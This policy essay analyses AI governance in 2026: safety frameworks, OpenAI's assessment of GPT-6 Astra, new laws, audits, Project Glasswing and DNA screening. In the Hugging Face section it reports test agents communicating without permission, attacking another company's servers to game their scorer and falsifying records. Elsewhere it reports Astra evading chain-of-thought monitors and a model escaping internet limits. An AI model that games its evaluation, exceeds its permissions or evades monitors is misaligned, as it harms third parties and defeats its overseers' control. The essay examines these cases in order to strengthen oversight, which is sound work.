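- publish voluntary security standards to keep thieves from stealing model weights

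Companies would comply mostly by sending accurate reports, which testers and whistleblowers could help to check. Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible and taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost. That is true of training officials, but less so of mandatory testing, which is also on their list and could delay a release.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for much the same thing at the international level. Its signatories want the tools for a slowdown to be ready before anyone decides on one. This approach also follows Collingridge's advice to keep options open, and recent American experience supports the approach. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had the power to make Anthropic switch off two models but no public procedure for deciding whether it should, and its export control office had too few people to catch many chip smugglers.

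The main danger is that the option of tighter control will be lost before anyone uses it. The IAEA was founded four years after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, while Amodei is worried about the next 6 to 12 months. Companies and their customers will also depend more on AI every year, which will make later restrictions more disruptive. Winter and Bullock treat long lead times as a reason to begin now, and they are right that even a halt would require inspectors and technical experts. But governments with that capacity would still need to know when to act, so the plan would be stronger if they also decided in advance which test results or incidents would trigger tighter rules.

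Anyone who shares MIRI's view of superintelligence would reject the assumption that the benefits probably outweigh the risks, and therefore the proposal to wait. For people who are unsure, waiting is the least burdensome of the four proposals and the easiest to combine with the others.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. The White House has since obtained a voluntary safety accord from six technology companies, while Congress has moved towards tighter chip controls.

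The United States and China have made small agreements about AI before. In November 2024 they agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, reported in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

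The dialogue does not appear to have produced any limit on AI development by early December. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but only in a footnote. The hotline could still be valuable in an emergency. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the United States could use it to tell China quickly that it had not ordered the attack.

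## Developers' safety frameworks and the laws built on them

Most leading AI companies already limit themselves to some degree through a safety framework, a published policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, with levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments to write one each. The European Union and several American states have since turned parts of these frameworks into law.

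A safety framework is a form of risk minimisation, because a company writes one on the assumption that it will keep building stronger models. But a framework can also lead a company to hold a model back, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

The process starts with a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

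- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal.

OpenAI then tests the model against the threshold. On 7 August 2026, after testing Astra for a few days, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Without waiting for a final result, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

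OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of attacks on known flaws, but it had probably seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without hints. Astra broke into the browser's official version after 41 hours in total and gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

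Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, found more limited abilities. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, although it could have argued from Irregular's result that Astra was below the threshold, or that one browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems. This is some evidence that a company can grade itself strictly, though the label also advertised the model's power.

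Developers then choose safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two dangers, that criminals might use the model and that the model might attack something without being asked. To counter criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added programs that block dangerous answers, and restricted suspicious accounts. It also added a monitor to guard against unrequested attacks, which reads the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and can stop a task.

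No single safeguard is enough. When testers used prompts designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI needed other safeguards as well. Four outside companies tested the model with those safeguards switched on and found no serious way round them. OpenAI found some in its own searches and says it has addressed them.

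OpenAI's leaders then judged the remaining risk on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. Their evidence included a test with a trap modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model can hide its reasoning or recognise that it is being tested. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

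The last step is to decide whether and how to release a model, and OpenAI used all three options that autumn. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High, with its existing safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September but limited access to its strongest cyber abilities, first to a small group of testers and then to vetted defenders. Astra completes 2.4 per cent of requests for a demonstration attack from ordinary users and 92 per cent from vetted users. OpenAI did not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

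The safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, tested Astra's biology safeguards and found that the model refused 83 per cent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused almost 5 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. Users still lose much less than they would if OpenAI withheld the whole model.

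### What the law adds

At first, little besides reputation held companies to their safety frameworks. New laws require the largest developers to have a framework, or to do much of what one contains.

| Rule | Start | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Developers must test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models |
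| **California's SB 53** | January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | Audits from 2028 | An independent audit every year |
| **White House accord** | Signed in September 2026 | Companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

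The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and applies its strictest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The laws differ far more in their penalties. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million. A $1 million fine would hardly deter such a company, though a public finding that it had broken the law might. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases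 a model.

Companies can also change the rules they are supposed to follow. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, but lets it rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it riskier for a company to break its commitments but does not stop it from weakening them.

OpenAI has written a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European laws. It covers models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally. TensorFeed, an AI news site, describes it as the legally enforceable part of OpenAI's policy, because the older Preparedness Framework goes further than the law requires.

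President Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", but it is not a law and no court can enforce it. California's attorney general could take a company to court for ignoring SB 53, while ignoring the accord would bring embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The accord may still speed up the use of outside auditors, since the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028.

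### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious failure of 2026 happened in July, during the kind of test that a framework depends on. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that they would not obscure the models' real abilities. The AI agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with each other.

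About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages anyway, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

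Impossible tasks were one cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and this 22 per cent accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. METR found that the agents were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. Some agents joined the attack even after noting that it was outside their assignment, and others refused to take part.

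OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security alert led staff to a test run that was misusing an internal service, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** after the service failed, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' access. It resumed the tests on 7 July.
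- **11–13 July:** the agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, told Hugging Face, and disclosed its own role on 21 July.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and admits that it had not extended its strongest safeguards to all internal tests. It isolated the research model and tightened the separation between test systems and the internet. It also began to monitor the chain of thought of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests that involve tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)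 reports that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. Better detection might not have been enough, because people received the alert of 27 June and let the run continue. The new 30-minute rule addresses this failure more directly than the monitor does.

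The incident shows that a company can protect the public from its released models and still cause harm with the models it is testing. Released models may behave differently. In OpenAI's later tests, the instructions and software that customers normally use reduced the tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100.

Existing laws might not have prevented the attack, because they mostly concern released models. OpenAI may not even have had to report it under SB 53, which defines a critical incident mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophes. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A regulator could argue that the attack qualified, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records it examined.

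### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

Anthropic's first framework promised to pause development if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. In February 2026 the company removed that promise, and its new policy does not commit it to pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, the same problem Roussel and colleagues describe in their racing model. SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change.

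The change shows that a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it chooses, but it is not evidence that Anthropic stopped testing or protecting its models. Anthropic's chief executive later called for a coordinated slowdown, which is consistent with the company's explanation that it objected to pausing alone. In 2025, OpenAI had also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

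OpenAI did stop several kinds of work in 2026, although no law required it to.

| Month | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| **July** | Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | It restored the work case by case after security checks |
| **July–August** | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release | It resumed after two weeks |
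| **August** | Its largest planned run of this kind | It restarted the run on 28 August |
| **September** | Training of its most capable models, after an agent got round limits on its internet access | By 23 October it was describing how it was resuming |
| **September** | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It was still holding the model back on 18 November |

OpenAI reported that the pauses caused great costs and delays to its research, while competitors continued. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August pause with Meta's faster pace. A company that cared only about winning would probably have paused less.

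But the July and August pauses followed an embarrassing attack on another company, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without outside scrutiny. They were also short, and OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough to resume. The September pause followed another escape from internet controls, which suggests that the earlier repairs were incomplete.

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence in the framework's favour. Press reports said that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, and that OpenAI shelved it before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company was holding it back to meet its safety standards. However, outsiders cannot tell how bad the results were, or whether OpenAI would have ignored slightly milder ones. The model also still exists inside the company, and the Hugging Face attack came from a model that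 had never been released.

### Who checks the companies

The main objection to safety frameworks is that developers set the thresholds, run the tests and decide whether they have passed, while a delay can lose them customers. Events in 2026 partly support this objection. OpenAI's decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra went against its short-term commercial interest, so commercial pressure does not always decide the outcome. But Anthropic weakened its promise explicitly because of competitors. OpenAI also began rewriting its framework in August, after what eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes as an admission that the rules were outdated. OpenAI will decide whether the rewrite improves or weakens them.

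Outside evaluators can work inside the companies, as METR did in early 2026 in a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator, METR found that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not withstand serious countermeasures. Events in July showed that this warning was reasonable, but no company had been obliged to act on it.

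The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows both the value and the limits of outside access. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They were not paid, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They established how many agents were involved and how the agents had cooperated. OpenAI gave them more time and data when they pointed out gaps, and METR says that nothing important was removed without the report noting it.

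However, OpenAI chose the period METR could study, could remove confidential information, and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from the review. METR therefore could not judge whether those repairs were adequate. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that it took care not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, whereas a public inspector with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation.

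**Audits** would give outsiders a regular role. Illinois will require one each year, and California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have done the same. An auditor could have discovered before July that OpenAI's monitors did not cover its internal tests, and could have asked who had authority to stop a run. But annual audits are too infrequent to catch a problem that grows within weeks. Only about two months passed between the first messages among agents in May and the attack. Auditors, like embedded evaluators, would be more independent if a regulator chose them.

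**Liability** makes developers pay for harm caused by their carelessness, which gives them a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. It works well for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, with an identifiable victim and a limited loss. It works much less well for the severe harm described in OpenAI's framework, because no AI company could pay hundreds of billions of dollars in compensation, and money cannot compensate the dead. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized losses, but insurers have little experience on which to base their prices.

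Liability law also has gaps. An injured person may struggle to prove that a particular model caused the harm, or that the developer was careless. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and do not require proof of carelessness. But only individuals can claim under them, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

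Evaluators can spot a danger early, auditors can find out whether a company follows its own procedures, and courts can make the company pay for harm afterwards, but none of them can stop a training run that the company wants to continue.

### When a framework becomes strict control

By November 2026 OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other dangerous industries have used them for decades. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain barred companies from operating offshore platforms unless they had submitted a safety case and the regulator had accepted it.

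OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. A committee of its foundation's board may oversee these decisions. The company also promised in a September 2026 policy statement to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. These measures are still risk minimisation, however strict, because OpenAI writes and accepts the safety case itself and can change the procedure.

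If a government had to accept the same safety case before training could continue, its acceptance would be a licence. The company could no longer override a rejection because a competitor was catching up. But the regulator would need people who could judge the safety case, and some of the evidence is becoming less reliable. A safety case for Astra would depend partly on monitoring its chain of thought. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could evade this monitoring more easily than its predecessor could.

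The Hugging Face attack suggests that approval just before release would come too late, but a regulator cannot demand proof that a model is safe before anyone has tested it. The regulator could instead approve the testing site, including its isolation from the internet, its monitoring and staff's authority to stop a run. OpenAI already takes roughly this approach, relying most on containment during training and more on the model's own behaviour later. NIH's 1976 rules similarly required a university committee to certify the laboratory before an experiment began. A containment licence would require much less knowledge of the model than a release licence, and would apply at the stage where OpenAI's safeguards failed in July.

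## Resilience as an alternative to restricting AI

Safety frameworks, audits and licences apply to the companies that develop AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would instead put most of the effort into strengthening whatever an attacker would have to get past, such as hospital software and the companies that sell DNA. They argued for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and developed the argument in their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson.

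Their central claim is that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint and therefore fails suddenly. If a country's main defence is to keep dangerous models scarce, one theft of model weights or one discovery that makes training much cheaper leaves everybody exposed at once. Resilience consists of many separate defences, so the others still work when one fails. A hospital that updates its software, keeps backups and can run on paper for a few days is safer whether its attacker uses an American model, a Chinese model or no AI at all.

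### What the argument assumes

The case for resilience has five main premises:

1. AI changes the economy slowly, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures.
2. A model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be an advertisement or part of a fraud, and only the person who sends it knows which. Spam filters and browser warnings are therefore a better defence than a model that refuses to write emails.
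3. Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, and they know their own systems better.
4. Dangerous capabilities spread within months, whatever governments do.
5. Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments should choose measures that help under most assumptions and restrict few people.

Slow diffusion matters less to the risk of misuse than the title of the 2025 essay suggests. In their reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that slow diffusion supports their forecast about jobs. Misuse depends instead on the balance between attackers and defenders, since a criminal does not have to reorganise a company before using a new model. Slow diffusion could even make misuse worse, because hospitals and water companies are slow to adopt new defences.

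Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund research on AI risks, hire technical experts, set up early warning systems and protect whistleblowers. They expect these measures to help however AI develops. They also favour open-weight models and more competition between developers, but concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

### Attackers, defenders and software flaws

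The best historical evidence offered by advocates of resilience is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no person can match. Although anyone can download one, they have mostly helped defenders, who can run them on their own code before releasing it. Defenders also benefit because once every user has installed a repair, no attacker can use that flaw again.

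Attackers have two advantages of their own. They need only one flaw, while a defender must find and fix them all. A patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Anyone who has not yet installed the patch is then in more danger than before. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so if 95 per cent of them install a patch promptly, 300 are still exposed.

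AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a smooth transition. They recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved.

### How Project Glasswing works

The largest test of their approach so far is a programme that Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to the model to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and seven other named organisations, plus more than 40 that maintain important software, and offered up to $100 million in free use.

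For open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain, the process has five steps:

1. The model scans a project's code and lists possible flaws.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces each flaw and judges how serious it is. Anthropic skips this step for some reports, in certain cases because the maintainers ask it to.
3. Anthropic reports the flaw privately to the maintainers.
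4. The maintainers write a patch and release it.
5. Users install the patch. Anthropic holds back the full technical details for several weeks to give them time.

The AI model Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The FFmpeg case weakens the comparison with fuzzers because it suggests that the new models find kinds of flaws that the older tools miss.

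In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. If he is right, there was little point in keeping the model from the public, because attackers could already find the same flaws with other models.

### Many flaws found, few repaired

In May 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the disclosure programme's early figures for open-source software to a security mailing list. Anthropic (2026) updated the figures on 2 November.

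| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaws reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Projects affected** | 281 | 680 |
| **Flaws known to be patched** | 97 | 629 |
| **Share patched** | 6% | 12% |

The model had listed almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, so most had not reached a maintainer. The 12 per cent figure slightly understates progress, because many of the reports were recent and some of the unchecked ones may be wrong. But a released patch protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic does not know how many have.

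The partners' results are larger and harder to check. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that this figure comes from only 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 patches have been released, or about 7 for every 100 flaws found by the partners and Anthropic together.

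VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. The company, which sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. But the ledger seems to lag behind the dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier post by the same analyst, noted that the dashboard showed 421 patches in September, when the ledger showed 202. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched about 200 more flaws over the next two months.

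VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have repaired them in time. Attackers exploit only a small share of all published flaws, so the figure does not show whether Glasswing prevented much harm.

Too few people can check and repair code. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Unchecked reports add to their work. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanner.

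Organisations that pay engineers to fix their own code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two Firefox versions earlier. Defenders can use the same tools, as Kapoor and Narayanan rightly say, but the tools help most where somebody has time to act on the results. Anthropic's first commitment included $4 million in donations to open-source groups, compared with $100 million in model use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) later announced a $35 million fund to secure open-source software.

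### Who was left out

Project Glasswing's first participants were mostly large technology companies. On 2 June, Anthropic conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that power, water, healthcare and communications had not been well represented. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in those industries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also gained access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

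Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. A small clinic can benefit without having Mythos, because it is safer once Microsoft has fixed Windows and the clinic has installed the update. But nobody in the programme was checking the clinic's own network, or the specialised medical software that only a few hundred clinics use.

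In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme with three levels of access. Individual researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply for the lowest level. The highest is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight control, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its members.

Glasswing is also a restriction on AI, though a temporary and voluntary one. It gave defenders a head start only because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access may help in the short run and call Glasswing important but insufficient. The head start was short, because Anthropic released Fable 5, the safeguarded public version, nine weeks after the programme began. The US government's June order then briefly cut off the defenders as well.

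### How much time defenders have

How long a head start stays useful depends on how soon attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. Open-weight models matter most, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards with further training. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

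These estimates compare test scores, and a developer may tune its model to do well on tests, so the real lag could be longer. It could also be zero if somebody steals a closed model or bypasses its safeguards.

Users are often slower than that. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, after patches became available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already using.

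Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the day a new closed model appears, and the number of unpatched systems halves every 55 days once a patch exists. If the patch takes 30 days to write and an open-weight model catches up after 120 days, users have 90 days to install the patch before then. The share of systems still exposed at that point is 0.5 to the power of 90/55, or about 32 per cent. The same calculation applies to the other cases.

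| Patch available after | Exposed if the lag is 4 months | Exposed if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| **30 days** | 32% | 10% |
| **90 days** | 69% | 22% |

The calculation probably underestimates how long the slowest users take to patch. It implies that only 1 per cent of systems would still be unpatched after a year, while Verizon found about 8 per cent. Organisations also tend to fix flaws on the government's list sooner than other flaws.

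There is no single study that compares hospitals, utilities and small firms, but the available evidence suggests that many of them would miss a four-month deadline:

- **Hospitals:** The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. Some hospital equipment runs on software so old that its maker no longer issues patches.
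- **Utilities:** North American grid rules give power companies 35 days to assess a patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk. A plan can postpone installation much longer, because a company may have to shut down equipment to update it.
- **Small firms:** In the British government's 2025 survey of cyber security breaches, only about a third of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Most British businesses are small.

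Anthropic has responded by shortening its disclosure deadlines. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 the company will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because different models increasingly find the same flaws. It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure. A shorter deadline pushes maintainers to write patches faster, but if they miss it, attackers can read about an unpatched flaw.

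Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that if nonproliferation gains only a few months, governments should put resilience first. The table partly supports this, because a faster patch protects many users without reducing anyone's access to AI. But extending the lag from four months to seven also cuts the exposed share by about two thirds in both rows. A restriction that extended the lag by three months could therefore make resilience much more effective, provided defenders used the time.

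### Screening orders for DNA

Patches cannot stop a biological attack, so in biology Kapoor and Narayanan look to the physical steps that an attacker has to complete. One is obtaining DNA. Laboratories routinely order it by email from companies that build it to specification, and in 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces bought this way. A company that screens its orders typically does the following:

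1. The customer submits a sequence, written in the four letters of the genetic code.
2. Software compares it with the genes of dangerous microbes and toxins. It also checks which protein the sequence would produce, because different sequences can produce the same one.
3. If there is a match, a biologist judges whether it matters. Many matches are harmless, since dangerous microbes share most of their genes with ordinary ones.
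4. For a worrying order, the company checks who the customer is, where they work and why they need the DNA.
5. The company ships the order or refuses it, and may report the customer to the authorities.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium says its members, who promise to screen orders, have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. An attacker who knew about the screening could go to one of the other sellers, so the share of attackers it would stop could be lower than 80 per cent. Desktop machines that print short pieces of DNA could also let a laboratory avoid ordering DNA.

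Tests have found serious gaps in the usual screening. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, used simple disguises to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The pieces were harmless on their own, and turning them into a live virus would have taken considerable skill.

In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins into more than 70,000 variants, many of which got past screening software. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. The update took months, and it is the kind of defence Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

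Legal requirements to screen orders for synthetic DNA are weak. American guidance has recommended since 2010 that companies screen orders, but it is voluntary. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen. President Trump ordered a revision of that policy in May 2025 and gave officials 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

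If governments make DNA screening compulsory, it becomes a form of strict control, applied to DNA instead of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as resilience because it works whether or not the attacker used AI. But it depends on a chokepoint, which cheaper desktop DNA synthesisers could remove. They warn against relying on one chokepoint, which is a good reason to add defences that work after an attack has begun, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases, cleaning indoor air and preparing to make vaccines quickly.

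### Attacks that favour the attacker

In some fields, defence may lose however much governments spend on it. A software company can send a patch to a billion devices in a day, but protecting people from a new virus takes far longer. Regulators approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in record time, almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, but more than a million people had already died. Bostrom allowed that very strong defences could still help, but nobody has such defences against an engineered pandemic.

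Kapoor and Narayanan reply that, besides information, a bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which are hard to get, and that information about biological weapons was online before chatbots existed. They therefore see bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk. This argument is reasonable for a model that repeats what is in textbooks, but less convincing for one that can work out why an experiment failed and suggest what to try next, because that replaces some of the practical skill.

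The claim that restrictions backfire also holds better in some fields than in others. If software companies couldn't use a model that finds flaws in code, some flaws that it could have found would go unrepaired. But denying the general public detailed help with dangerous viruses would hinder very few defenders, since most people who work on vaccines have an employer who could vouch for them.

### Whether governments would pay for it

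Governments have to do more to build resilience than to impose a ban. They have to spend years passing laws, funding hospitals and utilities, and coordinating many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government's record is poor, and blame decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions. The record has not improved recently, as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American utilities and hospitals defend themselves, lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

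Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which they would need for every future technology too. This is good advice, but it leaves open what a government should do if it fails to improve. Kapoor and Narayanan also judge nonproliferation by its practical failures, such as leaks and rivals that catch up, but judge resilience partly by what a competent government could achieve. A fair comparison would consider how governments would really enforce restrictions and how they would really fund resilience.

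Even so, underinvestment is a weaker reason for restricting AI than it may seem. If a government has left its hospitals undefended, delaying AI by a few months will only postpone the attacks on them.

### Resilience against a misaligned superintelligence

The hardest case for resilience is an AI system that outthinks the people defending against it. Secure networks, DNA screening and good backups would hinder it, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that defences against misuse would also protect against misalignment. But no known combination of these measures would contain a superintelligence. It could find weaknesses faster than people could repair them, or persuade people to help it.

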